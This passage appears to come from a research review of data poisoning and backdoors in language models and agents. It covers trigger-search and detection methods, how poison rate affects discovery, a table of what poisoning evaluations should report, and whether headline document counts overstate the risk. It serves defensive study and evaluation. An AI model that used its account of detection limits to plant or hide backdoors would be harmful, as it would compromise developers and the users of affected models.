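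In a benchmark of methods for finding backdoor triggers, the most successful method tried about 24,000 tokens one by one and ranked them by how often they set off the backdoor behaviour. It found the trigger wherever the backdoor worked well. However, the researchers had made sure the real trigger was among the candidates, which a defender can't do. Longer triggers would also be harder to find this way, since 24,000 tokens form 576 million ordered pairs. Three methods that used gradients to search for the trigger never found it, and produced general-purpose jailbreaks instead. All the models were trained on data in which 1% to 10% of examples were poisoned, so the benchmark doesn't show how easily a defender could find a backdoor planted by very few documents.

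Another approach tries to get the model to output poisoned data it has memorised. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* describes a Microsoft scanner that works this way. The scanner reconstructed a working trigger for most of the six models tested with an insecure-code backdoor. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the idea on a different backdoor by having the model generate text freely 512 times. Only one output was related to the backdoor.

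A low poison rate could make this much harder. If a model wrote each kind of text as often as it appeared in training, poison that made up 0.00016% of the tokens would turn up about once in 620,000 samples. This is a crude estimate, since models don't reproduce their training data so evenly, but it shows how the chance of finding a backdoor by sampling could depend on the poison rate even if the backdoor itself depends on the count.

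Some defences avoid the search. The same threat analysis cites probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, which detected the start of backdoor behaviour almost perfectly in test models without knowing the trigger. For agents, Hu and colleagues recommend screening commands before they run, limiting what the agent may do, and asking a person to confirm risky actions. None of these defences depends on the size of the corpus. Voting among models trained on separate data also limits the effect of a given number of poisoned documents, but it greatly reduces quality. Post-training removes some backdoors but not others.

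### What an evaluation should report

A result given only as "0.1% poison" or "250 documents" can't be compared with results at other scales. An evaluation needs to report at least the following.

| Item | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Poison count, before and after filtering and deduplication, and the number of passes through the data | The model learns only from the copies that reach it |
| Poison rate, in both tokens and examples | Average length has ranged from about 50 tokens to 1,680 |
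| Data volume | It connects the count to the rate and makes dilution measurable |
| Model size | Larger models often learn the poison from fewer examples |
| Learning rate and its schedule | A sixteenfold change moved one threshold from 90 examples to 20 |
| Batch size | It affects how many poisoned examples share a gradient step |
| Placement of the poison | The same number can work when spread out and fail when it all comes first |
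| Post-training, with results before and after | A backdoor may fade, or become visible only later |
| Measure of success, attempts per prompt and number of runs | One agent backdoor scored 51% on a single attempt and 93% over 32 |

The most useful comparison is to train the same model with the same recipe on two corpora of different sizes, first with the same number of poisoned examples in each, then with the same proportion.

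Evaluators should report a filter's recall, its false-positive rate and the number of poisoned documents it misses. Precision, the share of flagged documents that are poisoned, depends too much on the proportion of poisoned examples in the test set. With *TraceGuard*'s average figures, precision would be 95% if half the examples were poisoned, but about one in 57,000 with 250 poisoned documents among 260 million.

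### Do the headline counts exaggerate the danger?

The figure of 250 documents can sound worse than it is, because it describes an attack that made base models with no post-training produce gibberish. When Hu and colleagues used 2,500 documents, ten times as many, to plant their more harmful agent backdoor, it worked on only 1.4% of prompts after post-training. Carlini and colleagues found no sign that anyone had used lapsed domains to poison two image datasets, although their search covered only that method and ended in 2022.

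Anthropic argues that the result helps attackers less than it might seem to. It says their main difficulty was always getting any chosen page into a training set, and that someone who could guarantee one page could make it longer. This assumes that one long page is as effective as many short ones, which the 72 pretraining runs did not test. The UK AI Security Institute, which took part in the same study, emphasises that almost anyone can publish text that ends up in training data. Both points fit the estimates from Graf and colleagues, in which posting is easy but each attempt has a small chance of success.

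Anthropic also describes poisoning as "somewhat defense-favored", because attackers must commit to their poison before the defender inspects the data and model. But the detection results suggest this advantage is modest for a defender who doesn't know what to look for.

The danger to larger models comes from how the required number of poisoned documents scales, and 250 is only one example of that number. Suppose a harmful agent backdoor needs 500,000 short documents, as many as Hu and colleagues used in their main runs. Few attackers could place that many today. If the backdoor required a fixed proportion of the training data, developers could expect to outgrow the threat as their datasets grew, but they couldn't expect this if it required a fixed number of documents.

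Current evidence suggests that a few hundred poisoned documents could realistically make a base model malfunction on a chosen phrase, but it has not shown that they could take over a finished agent. It gives developers little reason to rely on a larger corpus as a defence against either attack. Developers who wrongly assume that an attacker must poison a fixed proportion of the corpus become more exposed as their corpora grow. The opposite mistake, assuming that a fixed number of documents is enough, leads them to spend too much on screening.
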